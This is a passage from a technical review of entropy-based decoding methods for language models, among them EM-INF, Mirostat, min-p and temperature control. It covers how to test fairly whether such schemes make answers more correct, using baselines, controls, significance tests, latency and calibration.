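| Llama-3.1-8B | Physics | 17.5 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 20.4 |

EM-INF did better than greedy decoding in eight of the nine rows. Adaptive temperature did better than EM-INF in five of them, so changing the order of the lower-ranked tokens doesn't seem essential.

Lower entropy alone doesn't easily explain the gains. A temperature of 0.1 is already close to greedy decoding, since it turns probabilities of 60% and 40% into 98% and 2%. Lowering entropy further should bring the results closer to those of greedy decoding, yet the two methods usually scored above both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. The pattern holds across three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but many of the differences are small. On AIME, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 13 of 90 problems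 with EM-INF and 10 with greedy decoding. Repeating the experiment from a higher temperature, with several runs for each method, would help.

On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, Qwen2.5-32B solved seven of 65 main problems with EM-INF and three without it. GPT-4o solved six, so the paper's claim that the method can match or exceed GPT-4o depends on one problem. On the 288 subproblems, EM-INF scored 27.1% and GPT-4o 35.4%.

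The paper also describes EM-INF as three times more efficient than a majority vote. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 38 with EM-INF and 36 with a vote among four solutions. With greedy decoding, which takes about as much compute as EM-INF, it solved 37.

Agarwal and colleagues say that lowering entropy helps only if the model is already capable at the task and tends to be correct when it is confident. They tested these limits with related methods that train a model to lower its entropy without using any correct answers. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics average from 24.9% to as much as 42.9%, close to the 43.9% from reinforcement learning with correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the MATH score from 40.6% to at most 42.2%, compared with 52.0% using correct answers, and lowered the score on another benchmark, Minerva, from 22.4% to about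 19%. It made almost no difference when Qwen2.5-7B had to predict individual people's values from their other opinions (65.9% before and at most 66.3% after).

They also found that EM-INF helps less when combined with a vote among many solutions, because lower entropy makes the solutions more alike.

### Why one approach helped and the other didn't

EM-INF and adaptive temperature only lower entropy, and they don't change a step whose entropy is already at the floor, such as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A controller with a target entropy of 0.3 raises the temperature at that step, which can make a safe step risky. This may have mattered more than usual for the controller's 4-bit model, since *ReSET* found that compression already makes errors at confident steps more likely.

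Lowering entropy should help most when the original sampling was too random and the model's higher-ranked tokens are usually the better ones, as when a capable model solves school mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. When the model's first choice is usually wrong, lowering entropy means fewer of the sampled answers are right, so there are fewer right answers to select by voting or unit tests. A designer needs to test the model on problems with known answers to find out which case applies.

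### Mirostat and the control of surprisal

Feedback control of a model's uncertainty is older than entropix. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, designed a controller for open-ended text, where the usual failures are repetition and incoherence. It steers the surprisal of the tokens the program actually draws towards a target τ, in bits. The program

1. starts with a limit μ = 2τ;
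2. estimates s, which describes how quickly the probabilities fall with rank, assuming that the token of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/iˢ;
3. computes from μ and s how many top tokens to keep, and samples one of them;
4. lowers μ if that token's surprisal was above τ, raises it if it was below, and returns to step 2.

For a vocabulary of N tokens, the number to keep is

k = [(s − 1)·2^μ / (1 − N^(1−s))]^(1/s).

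With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and s = 1.1, a limit of 4 bits keeps about 2 tokens, a limit of 6 bits keeps about 8, and a limit of 8 bits keeps about 28.

Mirostat computes surprisal from the model's original probabilities, before removing any tokens. Truncation therefore changes the measured surprisal only by changing which tokens Mirostat draws. In an entropy controller, however, temperature can change the measurement by rescaling the distribution.

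Basu and colleagues tested Mirostat mainly on the smallest GPT-2 model. With small values of k or p in ordinary top-k and top-p sampling, surprisal fell and repetition increased as the text grew longer, which they call the boredom trap. With large values, surprisal kept rising and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. Mirostat kept surprisal near its target over 900 tokens. Repetition depended mostly on the average surprisal, regardless of the sampling method, and repetition of whole sentences almost disappeared above about 3 bits.

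In one test, 43 raters scored texts at four levels of average surprisal between 2.5 and 5 bits. Texts at 3 bits scored best for fluency, coherence and quality. At the same surprisal, raters gave similar scores to Mirostat and top-p. Mirostat's advantage is that it reaches the chosen level without trial and error.

None of these tests measured whether the text was true. In one example, Mirostat continued a passage about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with a target surprisal of 1.8 bits and an actual average of 1.83. The continuation falsely places Shannon at a naval intelligence centre in Norfolk, Virginia, during the war, and repeats one of its sentences almost word for word.

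The target entropy that worked best for GPT-2 prose, three bits, is also a poor starting point for mathematics. Three bits is 2.1 nats, about three times the threshold above which the most uncertain fifth of Qwen3-8B's tokens fall. To maintain that target, a controller would have to push a reasoning model towards improbable tokens through most of a solution.

### Maximising entropy to avoid repetition

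In *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal*, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues pursue the opposite goal, which is to make text as varied as possible without making it too improbable. They maximise the total entropy of the sampling distributions while keeping the expected surprisal per token, measured with the model's original probabilities, at or below a limit γ.

They prove that the best solution is ordinary temperature sampling with one fixed temperature for the whole text. Finding that temperature requires the token distributions for the entire text, which aren't available during generation. At each step, their online method therefore computes the single temperature that would have used exactly the allowed budget over all the steps so far, and samples the current token with it. Under certain conditions on the distributions, the entropy lost per token compared with the best fixed temperature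 shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

The theorem also gives a reason not to hold every token at the same entropy. For the two steps in the earlier table, with probabilities of 0.99/0.01 and 0.6/0.4, a controller that holds each step at 0.3 nats gives a total entropy of 0.6 nats and a total expected surprisal of 0.97 nats. A fixed temperature of 0.45 gives the same total entropy but an expected surprisal of 0.64 nats, because it puts nearly all the randomness at the 0.6/0.4 step. The controller puts half of it at the 0.99/0.01 step, where the model strongly favored one token.

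The experiments used Llama-3-8B on two collections of questions and instructions. As the theory predicts, the online method produced higher entropy than a fixed temperature of 0.7 and slightly lower entropy than the theoretical best. But sampling at any temperature above 0.7 would usually produce higher entropy too. Sima and colleagues do not report accuracy or how often the text repeated itself, and they state that they did not aim to improve performance on tasks.

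To make the problem solvable, the theory assumes that each token distribution doesn't depend on the tokens the program chose before. But in a repetitive loop, each repetition tends to make the next one more likely, so the theory leaves out the process that causes the repetition.

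## Testing whether a scheme makes answers more correct

Entropy can fall without any change in accuracy, so a test has to score final answers and treat certainty as a separate result. It also has to compare the scheme with the best that ordinary decoding can do for the same effort. Many of the gains in earlier sections amounted to a few problems or came from a comparison with a badly chosen temperature. This procedure guards against both:

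1. Choose the accuracy measure before running anything, according to how people will use the answers. The pass rate suits a user who gets one answer, maj@k suits a vote, and pass@k suits only tasks where a program can check every attempt. Choosing later makes it tempting to report whichever measure improved.
2. Set some problems aside for tuning and use them to choose every threshold and temperature. A setting chosen on the test problems partly fits their noise.
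3. Tune the baselines on the same problems, with as many settings for each as for the new scheme. Otherwise the scheme has more chances to score well by luck.
4. Run the scheme with its trigger turned off. If the result differs from ordinary decoding, the two programs differ in something other than the scheme, such as the prompt or the scoring.
5. Run controls that intervene equally often without using entropy, to find out whether entropy contributes anything.
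6. Run every method on the same problems with several random seeds, and compare the results problem by problem. This removes much of the noise.
7. Measure certainty from the model's original scores, because a change of temperature alters entropy directly.
8. Measure time as well as tokens, on a server with a realistic load. Some schemes save tokens but make users wait longer.

### Baselines

Greedy decoding and sampling can give such different scores that a scheme that beats only one of them gives little evidence of making answers more correct. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. The table shows accuracy in percent.

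| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampling | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 31.7 | 14.3 | 28.0 | 10.8 |

A scheme that nearly always picks the top token could therefore score almost 27 points higher than sampling on HumanEval with Llama-3-8B and still be no better than greedy decoding. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can also change how models rank. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, Qwen2-7B was slightly ahead of Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7% against 23.5%) but behind it with sampling (16.1% against 18.4%). Sampling usually did slightly better than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval, which consists of simpler, open-ended instructions.

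These models date from 2024 or earlier and write fairly short solutions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined models that reason at length and found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's score by up to 15 points. Greedy decoding could therefore be a weak baseline for a reasoning model, so a test also needs a baseline with a tuned fixed temperature.

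Tuning the baseline's temperature as thoroughly as the new scheme means giving both the same number of trials. A scheme with three settings and five candidate values for each has 125 combinations, while a search over five temperatures has five. The designer can use the baseline's other 120 trials to test a finer range of temperatures and top-p or min-p limits, or can reduce the scheme's search to as many trials as the baseline gets.

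Comparing the baseline's score with published results for the same model also helps. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu did this for papers on reinforcement learning and pointed out possible discrepancies between the starting accuracy a paper reported and the official or standardised figure. If a baseline scores too low because the program misreads its answers, a new method can appear to improve reasoning when it only improves the formatting.

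Majority voting is the baseline for any scheme that generates extra text. If the scheme uses 3,000 tokens per problem and an ordinary solution uses 1,000, the scheme has to beat a majority vote among three ordinary solutions. The token count should include discarded branches, trial continuations and repeated attempts. A vote between two answers is no better on average than a single answer, because disagreements end in a tie, so for a scheme that uses less than three times the tokens, it is better to compare the two methods by plotting accuracy against tokens.

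Counting only tokens underestimates the computation a verifier uses. Arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so a 7B verifier does about as much arithmetic to read one token as a 1B model does to generate seven. A fair comparison would use the same computation for a vote over more sampled answers or for a larger model.

### Controls

A scheme that branches or inserts text changes both how much work the model does and where it does that work. To test whether the choice of location matters, the designer runs the scheme again with the same number of interventions at random positions. These positions should be of the same kind as the original ones, such as the start of a line, because inserting text in the middle of a word can do harm unrelated to entropy. They should also be equally far into the solution, since early branches can do better than late ones for other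 reasons.

There is no way to tell in advance how often the trigger will fire, so one way to set up a random control is to run the real scheme first and record how often it fires on each problem in each stretch of, say, 500 tokens. The control then intervenes the same number of times at random points within each stretch. If the control does as well as the scheme, the gain comes from the extra work and not from entropy.

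This control keeps the amount of work on each problem the same, so it doesn't test whether entropy is a good way to choose which problems get more work. For a scheme such as EAGER, which is meant to make that choice well, a second control can shuffle the budgets among the problems.

The inverted rule intervenes where entropy is lowest. If it does as well as the original rule, entropy is probably not a useful guide. For example, a version of *Cautious Next Token Prediction* that drew more trials at confident steps scored within half a point of the full method on GSM8K. If the inverted rule does worse, that is weaker evidence for entropy than it seems, because raising the temperature at confident tokens can turn text into nonsense, and any rule that avoids this would beat the inverted one. Comparing the original with a rule that intervenes at random positions is therefore more informative.

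A scheme that uses a verifier should be compared with a version that keeps the verifier but removes the entropy gate. In the tests of entropy-gated branching, beam search with the verifier already scored well above majority voting on GSM8K, so comparing the scheme only with voting would have made the verifier's gain look like the gate's. Another useful test replaces entropy with the top-token probability and retunes the threshold. If the results are the same, the simpler measure is enough.

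### How large a gain has to be

An AIME set for one year has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error of a single run is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091,

or about 9 points. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and a model that solves 75% of them has a standard error of 1.2 points. A gain of three points could easily be chance on AIME, but on GSM8K it is probably real.

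The standard error reflects chance in both the choice of problems and the random draws during sampling. Repeating the run with new seeds averages out only the draws. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each to measure the effect of the draws, and they report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a range between runs, since independent runs on 30 problems can't have a standard deviation much above 9 points. In their main results, models that solved more than a fifth of AIME 2024 had standard deviations of about 3 to 9 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

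One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The formula above gives 8.3 points. The measured figure is lower because problems the model always or never solves add no variation between seeds. Averaging ten seeds reduces the 4.8 points to 1.5. But adding seeds can't reduce the other source of uncertainty, about 6.7 points, in predicting the model's score on other problems like these.

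Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had built by training this one further with reinforcement learning. Open-RS2's developers had reported large gains, but it scored 31.3%, a lead of 2.6 points over the base model with a standard error of 2.9. DeepScaleR led by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 2.6, and by 8.0 points on AIME 2025. It was the only model trained from this base whose gains they found significant and robust across benchmarks. The study tested training methods, but results for a decoding scheme on the same 30 problems are subject to the same noise.

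Some variation comes from sources other than seeds. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, Song and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.5 points over 128 runs, with 13.4 points between the best and the worst. Independent sampling on 1,319 problems could produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at most, so something else probably differed between runs, possibly the hardware. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even though they averaged over several seeds.

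*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this can happen even with greedy decoding. The number of texts that a program processes together, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all affect how numbers are rounded. A tiny difference can change an early token, and a reasoning model may then reason differently from that point. A branching scheme changes the number of texts by design, so it can change answers even if its use of entropy has no effect. Running all methods on the same machine, in a mixed order and with several seeds, makes rounding differences less likely to favour one method.

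Paired tests make better use of the same data. Suppose a scheme solves 80 GSM8K problems that the baseline misses, and misses 50 that the baseline solves. If b and c stand for these two counts and n for the number of problems, the gain is (b − c)/n, or 2.3 points, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 0.86 points. The gain is 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence. Someone who knew only the two overall scores, 75.0% and 77.3%, would have to treat the runs as independent. The standard error would then be 1.7 points, and the same gain would not be significant.

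With few problems, an exact test is better. If a scheme wins four problems and loses one in a single run on 30 AIME problems, it is 10 points ahead. But if the scheme had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur 38% of the time, as often as five coin tosses give at least four heads or at least four tails. The smallest lead that would be significant at the 5% level is six wins and no losses, or 20 points.

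When there are several seeds, the program averages each method's results on each problem, then takes the difference between the two averages. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of problems. Ten seeds on 30 problems produce 300 answers per method, but treating them as 300 separate problems would make the result look more certain than it is. Giving both methods the same seed pairs their random draws only until the methods choose different tokens, because after that the draws apply to different texts.

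Researchers can estimate in advance how many problems a test needs. If two methods disagree on 10% of problems, a test needs about 2,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two percentage points. Most comparisons between branching methods and beam search in this field use far fewer.

### The dispute over min-p

Results for the truncation rule min-p show how much a comparison can depend on the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues say it performs better across benchmarks and temperatures. The table gives their accuracy percentages for Mistral 7B.

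| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the same temperature, min-p scores higher than top-p in eight of the ten comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But a user who can choose the temperature would choose 0.7 for both methods, where they differ by less than a point. At a temperature of 2, min-p scores 26.3% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, so its output was readable but hardly better than guessing. Top-p scores 6.5%, which means that most of its output contained no readable answer.

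In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) compared samplers that were given equal amounts of tuning. They ran 18 models (nine base models and their instruction-tuned versions) on GSM8K, with 31 temperatures, up to six settings per sampler and three seeds. For values of N from 1 to 100, they drew N random combinations of settings for each sampler, took the best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says that the sampler made little difference for 15 models and that top-p did better for the other three.

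Nguyen and colleagues objected that the sweep used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had copied that format from the min-p project's public notebook. A second sweep with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two Gemma 2 models.

The sweep selects each sampler's best settings using the test problems themselves, so it overstates every sampler's score. The bias should be similar for samplers with the same number of settings, so comparing them is reasonably fair. Each sampler can use its best temperature, so the results are consistent with min-p's advantage at high temperatures. They show that someone who only wants correct answers to school mathematics problems gains little from min-p.

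The two sides also disagree about a study in which 54 people rated stories for quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues originally wrote that min-p scored consistently higher than top-p across all settings, but they based this on a single test that pooled the settings. One of those settings was a top-p limit of 0.1, which usually leaves only the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, its stories scored 2.4 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 5.8 for the corresponding min-p setting, and this pulled down top-p's average. The original analysis also left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, which made up a third of the data.

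Schaeffer and colleagues included those ratings and ran 12 tests on the high-diversity settings, comparing min-p with each baseline at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five. Because running more tests makes a false positive more likely, they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. Under the stricter limit of 0.004, min-p was significantly better in only one test, which compared its quality score with that of sampling without truncation at a temperature of 3.

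That refutes the claim of a significant advantage in every setting, but it doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, which is slight evidence in its favour. However, each setting had only three stories, all written from one prompt. More raters would make the scores for those stories more precise, but wouldn't show whether another three stories would score the same.

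The latest version of the min-p paper includes the missing ratings and corrects top-p's AlpacaEval win rate from 50.07% to 50.43%, compared with 52.01% for min-p. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew their figures for how many projects use min-p. They defend comparing samplers at fixed temperatures because they say this matches how people use them, and they still conclude that min-p is better in both quality and diversity. They say a second human study, with longer stories and different settings, supports this. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p beat the other samplers in that study only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in other conditions.

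Later work hasn't settled the matter. In the coding agent test described earlier, min-p resolved more issues at a temperature of 1.5 than any of five sampling rules did at 1. This is evidence that a high temperature with min-p can sometimes beat a normal one, though the lead over the best of those rules is just under two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. But *Min-k Sampling*, by Ding, Li and colleagues, lists min-p, top-k and top-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, and min-p's GSM8K scores in the table above fit that description.

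The same argument has started over p-less sampling, which Tan and colleagues say consistently outperforms existing methods at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, objects that the main comparison tests each rival only at its default setting. With Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, top-p sampling with a tuned limit of 0.4 had an area under the accuracy curve of 0.264, almost the same as p-less sampling's 0.267. Schaeffer is a party to the dispute and describes the new sweeps of p-less sampling as preliminary, but these two figures come from the p-less paper. A method with nothing to tune is still useful if it matches a tuned rival, but it doesn't make answers more correct.

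### Latency and batching

A server usually groups requests from many users into a batch and runs the model once to produce the next token for each. This is efficient because reading the model's weights from memory takes much of the time, and each run reads them only once for the whole batch.

An entropy trigger can slow a batch of requests much more than a single request. If it causes a second run of the model at 5% of tokens, a single user's request takes about 5% longer. In a batch of 32 requests, the chance that at least one needs a second run at a given step is 1 − 0.95³² = 81%. If the other requests wait, the server does a second run at most steps, and each takes almost as long as a normal one because the server has to read the weights again. Processing the uncertain requests separately avoids some of the waiting but makes the program more complicated.

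Branching puts a different kind of load on the server. Thirty-two branches can run at the same time on an idle server, so one user may notice little delay. On a busy server, they take up places that 31 other requests could have used. Each branch also needs memory for its own text after the fork. A verifier adds further pauses if the search has to wait for the candidates' scores.

A useful report gives the typical and 95th-percentile waiting times, and the number of problems completed per hour at a realistic load. The amount of compute an adaptive scheme uses also varies from run to run, because the trigger fires at different places. *ReasonBENCH*, which repeatedly tests ten reasoning strategies on six benchmarks, reports confidence intervals for cost as well as quality.

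### Measuring certainty

To measure calibration, a program needs a confidence for each final answer. For a problem with a short answer, this can be the share of samples that agree with it. The program sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total.

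Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A scheme then raises the two confidences to 0.99 and 0.75 without changing any answers. The calibration error rises to 0.17, although accuracy stays at 70%. AUROC stays at 0.62 because the ranking of answers by confidence hasn't changed. Reporting only AUROC would therefore hide the overconfidence, while calibration error alone wouldn't show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

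Estimating calibration error reliably takes a lot of data. With 30 answers in ten bins, each bin holds about three. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated at a confidence of 0.5, the measured accuracy in a bin of three would differ from 0.5 by 0.25 on average. Using fewer bins and several hundred problems gives a more reliable estimate.

Token entropy depends on the temperature at which the program measures it, so the program should run the same model at a temperature of 1 over the finished texts from both methods and compare the entropies. If the difference disappears, the scheme only rescaled the probabilities. If it remains, the scheme led to texts that are more predictable to the model, which may reflect better reasoning or just repetition.

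### Combining accuracy and certainty

The table applies when the scheme and its baseline used the same amount of computation. "More certain" means a higher average confidence in the final answers.

| | More certain | About as certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | The scheme works; check calibration to see whether the extra certainty is justified | The scheme works, but confidence doesn't reflect the improvement | The scheme works, possibly because it explores more alternatives |
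| No meaningful difference | The model only looks more certain; reject the scheme | The scheme has no useful effect; use whichever method is simpler | The scheme adds variety; test pass@k if a program can check answers |
| Fewer correct answers | Harmful and hard to notice, because the mistakes look confident | Harmful; reject the scheme | Probably too random; try a lower temperature |

The middle row requires evidence that any difference is small. A designer could decide beforehand that a change of less than one point doesn't matter, and then require the whole confidence interval to lie between −1 and +1. An interval from −6 to +13 points, like that of the feedback controller in the previous section, is consistent with all three rows, so the designer would need to test more problems to choose between them.

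Even a result in the top row doesn't show that entropy caused the gain. If random interventions produce the same gain, the designer can remove the entropy trigger and keep the extra computation.
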